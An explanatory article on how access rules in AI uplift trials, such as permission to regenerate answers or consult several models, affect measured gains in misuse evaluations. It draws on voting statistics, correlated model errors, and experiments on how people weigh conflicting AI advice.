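# Whether participants in AI uplift trials may regenerate answers and consult several models

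## What an uplift trial measures and why the access rules matter

A human uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without one. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, then compare the results. The method comes from medicine, and researchers have since used it in programming, education, legal work and laboratory biology. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Seven of the 16 trials they discussed dealt at least partly with misuse, meaning whether AI could help an attacker.

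People who want to carry out a biological attack have rarely had the training and resources to do it, and AI might narrow that gap, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Many leading developers have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and they cite the results when they publish claims about a model's risk, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Governments also use evaluations, both in law and through their AI safety institutes.

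For some years developers could rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers without human help. As long as models scored below experts, the results were some reassurance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in an essay on a 2025 biology trial that models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so the scores no longer provide that reassurance. But a high score doesn't show that an untrained person could make use of the model, so researchers have to test that by watching people try.

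Anyone who runs such a trial must also decide what participants may do with the AI, such as whether someone who doubts an answer may ask for another or put the question to a different company's model. The trial's main result depends partly on these access rules.

### The basic design

The simplest uplift trial has two groups, called arms. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of laboratory biology and gave them all the same routine exercise. Five had the internet, and the other five had the internet and one OpenAI model. Because chance decides who gets the AI, a large difference in results is hard to explain by a difference in initial talent. With only ten people, though, one arm can easily end up more talented by chance, which is a good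 reason to run larger trials.

The control arm usually keeps the internet because that is what a person without AI would use. The trial then measures what AI adds to search engines, textbooks and videos. Paskov and colleagues found that control arms vary widely, and that some researchers give them human experts or other software. One of their interviewees said the comparison is always with some earlier technology, since programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants.

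*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that METR's essay discusses. The researchers assigned 153 novices to an internet arm (the control) or an AI arm for eight weeks of laboratory work. They blocked chatbots and search engines' AI summaries on the control arm's laptops, and they blocked email and messaging so that nobody could consult a friend. Blocking chatbots matters because, if AI helps, a control participant who uses one raises the control arm's results and makes the AI look less useful than it was.

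Scoring should be blind, so that the judges do not know which arm the work came from. Hong and colleagues gave participants coded identities and mixed the samples from both arms before assessment. But nobody can hide the treatment from the participants. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that no placebo for a language model exists, so people's expectations of AI may account for some of the effect a trial measures.

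The task also has to be hard enough. If most of the control arm can finish it unaided, AI has little room to show an effect, as Romero-Severson and colleagues point out about their own exercise.

### Three ways to state the same gain

Suppose that each arm has 200 people. Without AI, 10 of them succeed, which is 5%. With AI, 30 succeed, which is 15%. (All these numbers are invented.) Researchers can report the result in three ways:

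- The risk difference is 15% minus 5%, or 10 percentage points: ten more successes for every hundred people who get the AI. "Risk" is medicine's word for the chance of an event, welcome or not.
- The risk ratio is 15% divided by 5%, or 3.
- The odds ratio compares successes with failures. The odds are 10 to 190 without AI (0.053) and 30 to 170 with it (0.176), and the second figure divided by the first gives about 3.4.

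The measures part company when the starting point changes.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 | about 3.4 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Both rows describe ten extra successes per hundred people, yet "AI tripled the success rate" sounds far more alarming than "AI raised it by a fifth". The difference in success rates is more direct for estimating how many more people could do something dangerous, because one can multiply it by the number who might try. Ratios are still common in the literature. Hong and colleagues report risk ratios for finishing a task and odds ratios for progress through its steps, so a reader comparing two published results should first check that they use the same measure.

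Ratios are also unstable when successes are rare. With 40 people in each arm, the same 5% and 15% are 2 and 6 successes. One more success in the control arm would cut the risk ratio from 3 to 2.

These calculations also apply when AI doesn't help. The difference can be negative and the ratios can fall below 1, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" over "uplift".

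### Why the same question can bring a different answer

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Suppose someone asks how long to leave bread dough to rise in a cool kitchen, and after the word "about" the model assigns 50% to "six", 30% to "eight" and 20% to "twelve". One run might draw "six" and another "twelve". Since each later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the second answer may well justify twelve hours, just as fluently.

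A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At the lowest temperature, the software always picks the most likely token and the answers nearly repeat, though small rounding differences in the hardware can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Most chatbot users never see this setting. The answers they get can also vary because a web search returns new pages or the developer has changed the model. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that nominally the same model refused more requests after an update.

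A single answer is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers, and a person can get others in several ways. *Resampling* means asking the same model the same question again, with a "regenerate" button or in a new conversation. Typing "are you sure?" is not resampling, because the old answer stays in the conversation and affects the reply. *Cross-model comparison* means asking different models the same question and comparing their answers. An *aggregation tool* is software that collects several answers and returns one, by voting, ranking or synthesis. Given "six", "six" and "twelve", a voting tool would return "six".

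### "Access to AI" is not one treatment

In a hypothetical case, four people with access to the same AI model must work out from a photograph and some notes why a pear tree drops its leaves in June.

Ana may ask each question only once and must work with the answer she gets. Ben may talk to the model for as long as he likes and ask it to explain itself, but he may not regenerate an answer. Chloe may regenerate answers. She asks her question in five fresh conversations, and three answers give a fungus as the cause while two give drought, so she knows the cause is uncertain. Dev may do everything Chloe does, and he also has models from four other companies and a tool that sends his question to all five models and returns a combined answer.

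A published report could truthfully say that each of them "had access to" the model, and readers often learn little more than that. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that the reports developers publish with their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project.

The four might still end up with the same results. If the model is nearly always right about pear trees, Ana loses very little. If all five models make the same mistake, Dev's tool will return it, and he may trust it more than he should. Chloe still has to decide between fungus and drought, and may have no way to tell which is right. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless see a real gap in trials that supply a single model, because people outside a trial can check one model's information and logic against another's. That is a sound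 reason to doubt that Ana's result can stand in for Dev's, but it does not establish how much the two results differ.

### Whose gain the number describes

A trial's *estimand* is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate. To define it fully, researchers name the population, treatment, comparison and outcome before they collect any data. The access rule is part of the treatment. For the pear tree, researchers could compare untrained adults who have the internet plus one answer per question from a named model with untrained adults who have only the internet. The estimand would be the difference between the two groups in the share who reach the right diagnosis within two hours. Giving the first group any number of answers from five models, plus a combining tool, would change the estimand even if everything else stayed the same. Either estimand is valid, but readers will be misled if they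 take a result for the narrow one as a result for the broad one.

The estimand also depends on whether researchers want to measure the effect of being offered something or the effect of using it. Suppose they let 100 people resample freely and only 30 ever do. If resampling raises the success rate of those 30 by 20 percentage points, and the permission makes no difference to the other 70, then the permission raises the average success rate across all 100 by 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the standard terms, which are "intent-to-treat effect" for the 6 points and "complier average causal effect" for the 20.

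The 6 points may be the right figure for a company that wants to know what a chatbot will do for its staff. For misuse, the concern is a *determined actor*, someone with a harmful aim who spends the time, money and effort needed to get the best help available. Such a person would presumably ask again, so the 20 points are probably the better guide, but only a rough one, since the 30 who chose to resample may differ from a determined actor in other ways.

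Researchers cannot recruit determined actors, so they recruit stand-ins. Undergraduates made up 81% of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial, and all participants had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The general reason, according to METR's essay, is that a trial of this kind combines what the model can do and how well the participants draw it out in one number. Participants may be slow to learn, and outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use it after a few more years of practice.

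Some trial conditions may make AI's effect look larger than it would be outside the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and models without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, and a lone attacker might have neither. METR thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside them. A restrictive access rule is one of several influences on a trial's result and has to be weighed separately.

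The access rule can still determine whether a developer adds safeguards. Suppose a developer will add them if a trial shows a gain of 15 points or more. Under a rule like Ana's, the researchers find a gain of 10 points, and the developer releases the model as it is. Under a rule like Dev's, they would have found 16. They are unlikely to repeat the trial under the other rule, given that Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and, by METR's account, took a team of four more than a year. It therefore matters whether a ban on resampling, cross-model comparison and aggregation tools makes the measured gain too small, and by how much. That depends first on how much a second or a tenth answer helps.

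## What repeated answers and second opinions can add

Suppose someone half remembers a children's book and asks a model for the title, and the model gets such questions right one time in five. A single answer is wrong with probability 0.8. Five independent answers are all wrong with probability 0.8⁵, about 0.33, so the right title is among them 67% of the time. Ten answers would raise this to 89%. Researchers call the probability that at least one answer is right *coverage*. For k independent answers, each right with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

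The person will probably recognise the title when she sees it, so she gets nearly all of that benefit. But suppose she asks what year a village footbridge opened, and the five answers give several different years. If she can't tell which is right and picks one at random, she is right 20% of the time, the same as if she had asked once. Coverage is therefore the upper limit on how often people end up with a right answer. How close they come to it depends on how well they can recognise a right answer or check one with little effort, as programmers often can by running the code.

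The formula also assumes that the model has the same chance of being right on every question. A model that is right 20% of the time might instead always answer a fifth of the questions correctly and never the rest, in which case five answers cover no more questions than one. Real models fall somewhere in between. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, collected 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from three open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The most frequent answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7%. If these models had the same chance on every question, 16 responses would have included the right answer to practically all of them. When the most frequent answer was wrong, the right one was missing from all 16 responses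 more than half the time, so choosing among them more carefully would not have helped.

Coverage can be much lower on science questions. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, drew 12 answers per question from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. At least one answer was right on 98.6% of a standard set of mathematics problems, but on only 53% of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

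### Counting votes

Someone who cannot recognise the right answer can still ask several times and choose the most common answer. Suppose a model answers "Is Lisbon further west than Dublin?" correctly (it is) 60% of the time. Out of five independent answers, exactly three are right with probability 0.346, four with probability 0.259 and all five with probability 0.078. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time, 8 points more than a single answer.

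Now suppose the question is whether Reno is further west than Los Angeles. It is, but most people picture it further east, and the model is right only 40% of the time. The majority of five answers is right only 32% of the time, because voting favors whichever answer the model gives more often.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose mistakes are scattered, so that no wrong answer comes up as often as the right one. A large enough vote will then find the right answer. But if half the model's answers are the same mistake, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. The value of voting therefore depends on how a model's errors are spread as well as how many it makes.

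Researchers use the term *self-consistency* for regenerating one model's answer several times and taking the most common result. The early gains were large. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, a vote over 40 answers raised Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On harder questions, voting can make a right answer less likely. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to every GPQA Diamond question from each of two small models without a reasoning mode. The vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

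### Voting with reasoning models

Reasoning models already explore and discard ideas before they reply, so a vote among repeated answers might add less. This is hard to test by comparing different models, because they also differ in training and size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning users can switch on or off while everything else stays the same. Both sizes and four other open models answered each question in five question sets eight times.

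On the main mathematics set, going from one answer to a vote of eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had less room to improve because they began at about 95%, and voting cut the error rate by a quarter in both groups. On the other four sets, where accuracy started lower, voting cut the error rate by 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. Althoubi therefore rejects the conclusion, suggested by the raw gains, that voting works less well on reasoning models.

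The pattern of mistakes did change. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Turning reasoning on raised this rate in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. For the smaller Qwen3 on the main mathematics set, it rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning left fewer mistakes for a vote to correct, but those that remained were more alike and so harder to correct by voting. The largest model in this experiment had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

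*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) offers some evidence on strong commercial models from the American law school admission test. Ku sampled five answers per question from each of eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and found that sampling had no meaningful effect. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on the latest test with one answer per question, so a vote could correct almost nothing. Two small models scored only about 55% and had plenty of room to improve. For one of them, Ku trained a grader to score the reasoning behind each answer, and picking the best of five by that score helped. Evidently the samples included some right answers, and counting votes was a poor way to find them.

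Any gain from voting comes from the first several answers. In Liu's experiments, which used up to 32 answers, one model's accuracy stopped rising at about eight. Ma and Zhang asked their models for eight more answers after the first 16 and changed the result only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one, which almost never happened. A trial participant who regenerates an answer five or eight times has probably gained most of the benefit of voting.

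### What agreement is worth

Comparing several answers can also help a person judge how far to trust them. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, and their errors are independent. Both are right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they agree in 58% of cases. Someone who gets the same answer from both can therefore raise her confidence from 70% to 49/58, or 84%. If the answers differ, she knows the question needs more work.

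Errors are rarely independent, because some questions are hard for all models. In the second row below, each model is still 70% accurate, but the two fail together more often.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | They differ | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 9% | 42% | 84% |
| Correlated | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |

The correlated pair agrees more often (80% of the time, compared with 58%), but its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Someone who sees only the agreement might easily take it for stronger evidence.

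Comparing a model with itself is the extreme case. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected, 50 for each question. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. Across all the models and question sets that Ding tested, answers with more agreement were more often right, but the link was weak. GPT-4.1 is an older model without a reasoning stage, and Ding thinks a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. In a smaller check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7, which reasons before it answers, reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those.

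*Semantic entropy* refines this idea by grouping answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread, so that rewordings don't count as disagreement. Like the simpler version, it can expose a guess but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues, who drew 15 answers per question and tested how well semantic entropy identified the wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 on mistakes that varied from answer to answer and 0.46 on mistakes that the model repeated every time.

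### Different models make the same mistakes

Asking a second company's model should be a better check than asking the first model twice, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which Stanford runs, it compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

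Suppose the correlated pair in the table answers questions with four options instead of two. The two models are still wrong together 20% of the time, but their wrong answers may now differ. If those answers coincide a third of the time, as they would by chance, the models agree on the right answer in 60% of cases and on a wrong one in about 7%, so an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. At the rate Kim and colleagues found on Helm, they agree on a wrong answer in 12% of cases, and an answer they agree on is right 83% of the time. That is still well above 70%, so the second opinion is worth having.

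Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. This makes one leading model a weaker check on another, and newer models seem to be no less alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares responses to the same documents on a measure of "excess agreement". GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 against itself on a second run and 0.203 against Claude Opus 5, which is from another company, while two human readers scored 0.040 against each other. However, this measures only agreement, and two models can also agree because both are right.

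Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models judging other systems' work. The usual formula for correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives 10 / 2.89, so the ten models provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate commercial models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine models from seven families provide about two independent votes. These numbers are only a rough guide, because judging is a different task from answering questions, and the models may share preferences when judging that don't affect their answers in chemistry.

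Liu had four models from different companies answer each question once and measured how often their unanimous answers were right. On the mathematics set, the models were unanimous on 85% of problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA Diamond, the science set, 76.9% of unanimous answers were right. Liu traced the shared mistakes in science to conventions that every model applied, such as reporting a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use when the question called for another. Misuse trials in biology are presumably closer to the science result, in which case a novice who trusted every unanimous answer would be wrong about one time in four.

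### Another model, or the same one again

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes an early case for asking several models rather than asking the best one repeatedly. In its method, several open models answer a question, and further models use those answers to write a better one. This method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, against 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni, then one of the strongest models.

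But that comparison leaves out what the best open model could have done with as many attempts. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They compared a mixture of six open models with six answers from the strongest of them, using one model to combine the answers. The mixture scored 59.1% and the strongest model 65.7%. They repeated the comparison with three specialists, in general knowledge, code and mathematics. On every subject, resampling the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried. When they pooled the three subjects into one test, two of the mixtures came out ahead, by less than half a point. They argue that a mixture gains from variety but loses from its weaker members' poor answers, and that the loss is usually larger.

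Those models date from 2024, but Ma and Zhang's more recent experiment had similar results. They started with one model's vote over 16 answers and let a second model overrule it if enough of the second model's eight answers agreed on a different one. A stronger second model improved on a weaker first one, correcting about nine errors per hundred questions when the fewest answers had to agree. But no combination demonstrably beat the stronger model alone, even when that model voted over only its own eight answers. Another kind of second opinion did better. The researchers had a model write eight programs to compute the answer, then ran them. When at least six programs had to agree, this fixed 2.6 errors per hundred questions and introduced none.

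Liu reports the opposite result. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a vote among four different models solved 70.0% (21 problems), while a vote over 32 answers from Qwen3-235B alone solved 43.3% (13 problems). Part of that gap could come from having better models on the panel. But Liu also found a gain of 12.5 to 16.7 points from using distinct models when the panels were matched for size and accuracy, so variety itself seems to have helped.

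Liu's panel, however, scored only 36.9% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, while one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 63% by itself on the 48 GPQA questions that Ding gave it. The question samples and procedures differ, but such a large gap suggests that something in Liu's set-up, perhaps answers cut short or misread, held the models back. A vote among different models is good at repairing such failures, so the gain might shrink if the models were working properly.

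Other results in favour of mixing models are small or hard to generalise. In *Best-of-∞* (2025), a weighted vote of two models scored 93.3% on a competition where the better model alone scored 90.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) attributes its gains to mixing, based on a comparison with its best model running the same procedure alone.

On balance, this evidence favours resampling the best model, provided one knows which it is. Li and colleagues knew because they had the answer keys, but a novice in a laboratory has none and may choose a model because she already pays for it. If one model is right 70% of the time and another 50%, choosing between them at random gives her an expected accuracy of 60%. Comparing several models might let her notice that one keeps giving better advice and switch to it. Her gain would then come from finding the better model,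 and a trial that gave her that model from the start would provide most of the same gain without any cross-model comparison.

### Small gains over several steps

Most of the gains so far are a few percentage points per question, but practical work involves many questions in sequence. Someone who wants to repair an old film camera has to find the fault, order the right part and fit it. If she has a 50% chance at each step, she finishes with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If each chance rises to 60%, she finishes 21.6% of the time. The gain is ten points at each step and about nine points overall, but the risk ratio rises from 1.2 for a single step to 1.7 for the whole task.

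Compounding also magnifies the loss when voting makes each step less accurate. If she is right 40% of the time at each step, she finishes 6.4% of the time. If a majority vote of five lowers her accuracy at each step to 32%, as in the Reno example, she finishes about 3% of the time.

One hard step can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose that fitting the part takes a steady hand and succeeds 10% of the time regardless of the model's advice. Raising the success rate of each of the first two steps from 50% to 60% then raises that of the whole task from 2.5% to 3.6%, a gain of about one point. The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try. But a person who orders the wrong part finds out when it doesn't fit and can ask again. This feedback raises the success rate under any access rule. It may make resampling less important, because she can correct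 a bad answer later, or more important, if asking the same model again produces the same bad advice. Single-question benchmarks cannot show which effect is larger.

### Products that sample before they reply

Some products now do the sampling themselves. Google released one, Deep Think, to subscribers in August 2025. The subscription cost $250 a month at the time, according to the programmer Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app*. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a technique that lets Gemini "generate many ideas at once", consider them together and revise or combine them before answering. The Decoder, a technology news site, likens this to self-consistency, but with extra training that teaches the model to use its parallel lines of thought. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announces an update to the mode, which Google has also begun to offer to researchers through its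 programming interface.

Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) describes Model Council, a product from the AI search company Perplexity that puts a question to three models at once. A separate model then merges their replies into one answer that shows where they agreed and where they differed. AINews' *perplexity launches model council to cross validate ai answers across top models* reports that Perplexity offered it to subscribers on its Max plan and suggested using it to check facts.

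With products like these, a ban on regenerating answers does not prevent repeated sampling. Ana, the gardener who may ask each question only once, could ask Deep Think about the pear tree and receive a single reply that draws on many attempts. With Model Council, she would consult at least three models by asking once. The effect of a "one answer per question" rule therefore depends on the product, and limiting participants to one tool may not limit them to one model.

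Letting participants regenerate answers does not restore everything that a product has already discarded. For example, a simple tool might generate five answers and return the most common one. If the model gives the right answer to a question one time in five and the same wrong answer otherwise, the tool returns the right answer only 6% of the time. A participant who runs the tool five times has a 26% chance of seeing the right answer at least once, compared with 67% if she gets five answers directly from the model. She is therefore better off without the tool if she can recognise a right answer. Otherwise, the five direct answers will probably persuade her of the same mistake as the tool would.

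## How well people use several conflicting answers

A second answer helps a person only if she asks for it, notices where it differs from the first and picks the better one. As an invented example, suppose a student asks a model 100 true-or-false questions about local history, and on 40 of them a second answer would contradict the first. Because both answers come from the same model, the first is right on about 20 of those 40. If she always asked twice and always chose correctly, she would get about 20 more questions right.

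But suppose she asks again only half the time, so she meets 20 conflicts, and overlooks 4 of them because the answers are long. She would have got 8 of the remaining 16 right by sticking with the first answer. If she chooses correctly three times in four, she gets 12 right, a gain of 4 questions instead of 20. If she chooses no better than chance, she gains nothing.

### Never asking twice

Few experiments show whether people ask again, because researchers usually put the extra answers on the screen themselves. Indirect evidence suggests that people may not do so often. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment with AI-assisted search in which participants rarely clicked on the links to sources, which takes less effort than starting a new conversation.

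A single answer does not show that the next might differ. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability*, showed 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, one GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, two sets of ten answers to it. One participant was inclined to trust a single answer for lack of anything better, but concluded from a set of differing answers that the model had no idea.

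### Treating repetition as proof

In a 2024 experiment, researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They counted the United Kingdom as correct, but ChatGPT at the time sometimes said Germany. Participants guessed first, then read one, two or three AI-written passages, each of which argued for one of the two countries. Among those who read a single passage or several that agreed, 57 had started with a different answer from the AI's, and 54 of them switched to it. Nineteen of the 57 had started with the right answer and read only passages for Germany, and 18 of them gave up the right answer. A single passage persuaded 14 out of 15 people, so several agreeing passages could not have persuaded a much larger share.

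Some of Swoopes and colleagues' participants said they took a repeated answer as proof that it was correct. One, who was asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said that after getting the same main answer every time "I wouldn't even check Google". GPT-4 was right about Jupiter. But in one set of ten answers the researchers reproduce, to a logic puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother, eight begin by naming Keira, who can't have one because she is the oldest child in her family.

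*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of agreement more directly. The researchers asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Half the participants saw only the model's overall verdict. The others also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the overall verdict was right.

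People treated agreement among the partial verdicts as evidence anyway. When the partial verdicts agreed, displaying them raised the share of right verdicts that people accepted from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong verdicts that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Displaying conflicting partial verdicts changed almost nothing.

Outside this experiment, agreement usually carries some information, so it is reasonable to give it weight. But people seem to do so without asking where the agreement comes from. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people counted agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after researchers told them that only independent support should count.

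### Choosing the most fluent answer

In the 2024 experiment, some participants read three conflicting passages, two supporting one country and one supporting the other. Of the 54 participants whose first guess differed from the majority of the passages, 38 switched to the majority answer. Sixteen of the 54 had been right at first, and 11 of these switched to the wrong answer because two of the three passages supported it.

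Other participants chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that fitted what they already knew. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, and supporting detail can also mislead. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that adding an explanation made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Someone who regenerates an answer until she gets a thorough one may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

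A larger experiment, reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), measured how people weigh advice when their advisors disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisors. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. The advisors were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Participants made a prediction, read the advice and could then change their prediction.

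Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, people with three advisors finished at 73.7% accuracy and people with one at 70.6%. On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three advisors and 64% with one. The number of advisors made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

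People with three advisors behaved very differently depending on whether the advice was unanimous. The table covers cases where a participant's first prediction differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: 3–0 | Switched to a right majority: 2–1 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: 3–0 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
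| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When the panel was unanimous, people corrected more of their mistakes but also abandoned more of their right answers. One dissenting advisor reversed both effects. With five advisors, participants improved on their first predictions in all three tasks when the panel split four to one, and in none when it split three to two. Chloe's five answers about the pear tree also split three to two.

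### Running out of time

People tend to limit the time they spend reading several answers. Swoopes and colleagues allowed participants two minutes for one answer and four minutes for a plain list of ten, or 24 seconds per answer. Participants did not report a significantly heavier workload with ten answers, and the researchers suspect that participants may not have read the ten very thoroughly.

In the 2024 experiment, the researchers estimated that people understood the material better after two passages than after one, but worse after three. They attributed this to the extra reading and to participants' habit of following the majority. Tsuchiya and Baba likewise suggest that a nearly even split among five advisors overloaded people.

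Voting among a model's own answers can keep improving the result up to about eight answers. A person who reads the answers herself seems able to use only two or three, at least in quick tasks. An aggregation tool removes that limit by counting the answers for her, but it may also hide the disagreement that would have made her reconsider.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A person needs no skill to avoid just one of these, since she can ignore all advice or accept all of it. Avoiding both is difficult because she has to tell good advice from bad in each case.

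Someone who cannot do that should follow whichever party is right more often. Suppose a model can tell whether an old photograph dates from before or after 1900 with 75% accuracy, while a beginner is 65% accurate and an archivist 85%, and all their errors are independent. When the beginner and the model disagree, the model is right 62% of the time, so the beginner should defer to it, which raises the beginner's accuracy by 10 points. When the archivist and the model disagree, the archivist is right 65% of the time and should keep her own answer, because deferring would lower her accuracy by 10 points.

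Mishra and colleagues' participants, like beginners, were less reliable than the model they consulted. The model was right 75% of the time, but with its help they were right only 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what the screen showed. They overrode its advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. Showing partial verdicts made people follow the model more often but didn't make them better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers point out that following the model more often could have lowered accuracy if people had been more reliable than the model.

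*The Decision to Verify* (2026) similarly reports that people were more likely to reject a chatbot's correct answer, and get the question wrong, when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. They were more likely to accept a correct answer when another AI source confirmed it.

A novice in an uplift trial will often know less than the model, so relying on it too little may hurt her performance more than relying on it too much. Conflicting answers could then make her do worse by lowering her confidence in a model that is usually right. But when two models contradict each other, trusting them more does not help her choose between their answers.

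### When the model does better alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to fall short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks. They also did better where people working alone outperformed the AI, according to MIT Sloan, where the research took place. Presumably a person who knows more than the AI can also better judge when to use it.

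This average is compatible with AI helping people, because a person with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than she would have done on her own. Uplift trials compare people with AI to people without it. The review is also old for this field, and few of its experiments can have used a modern chatbot.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, any source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group.

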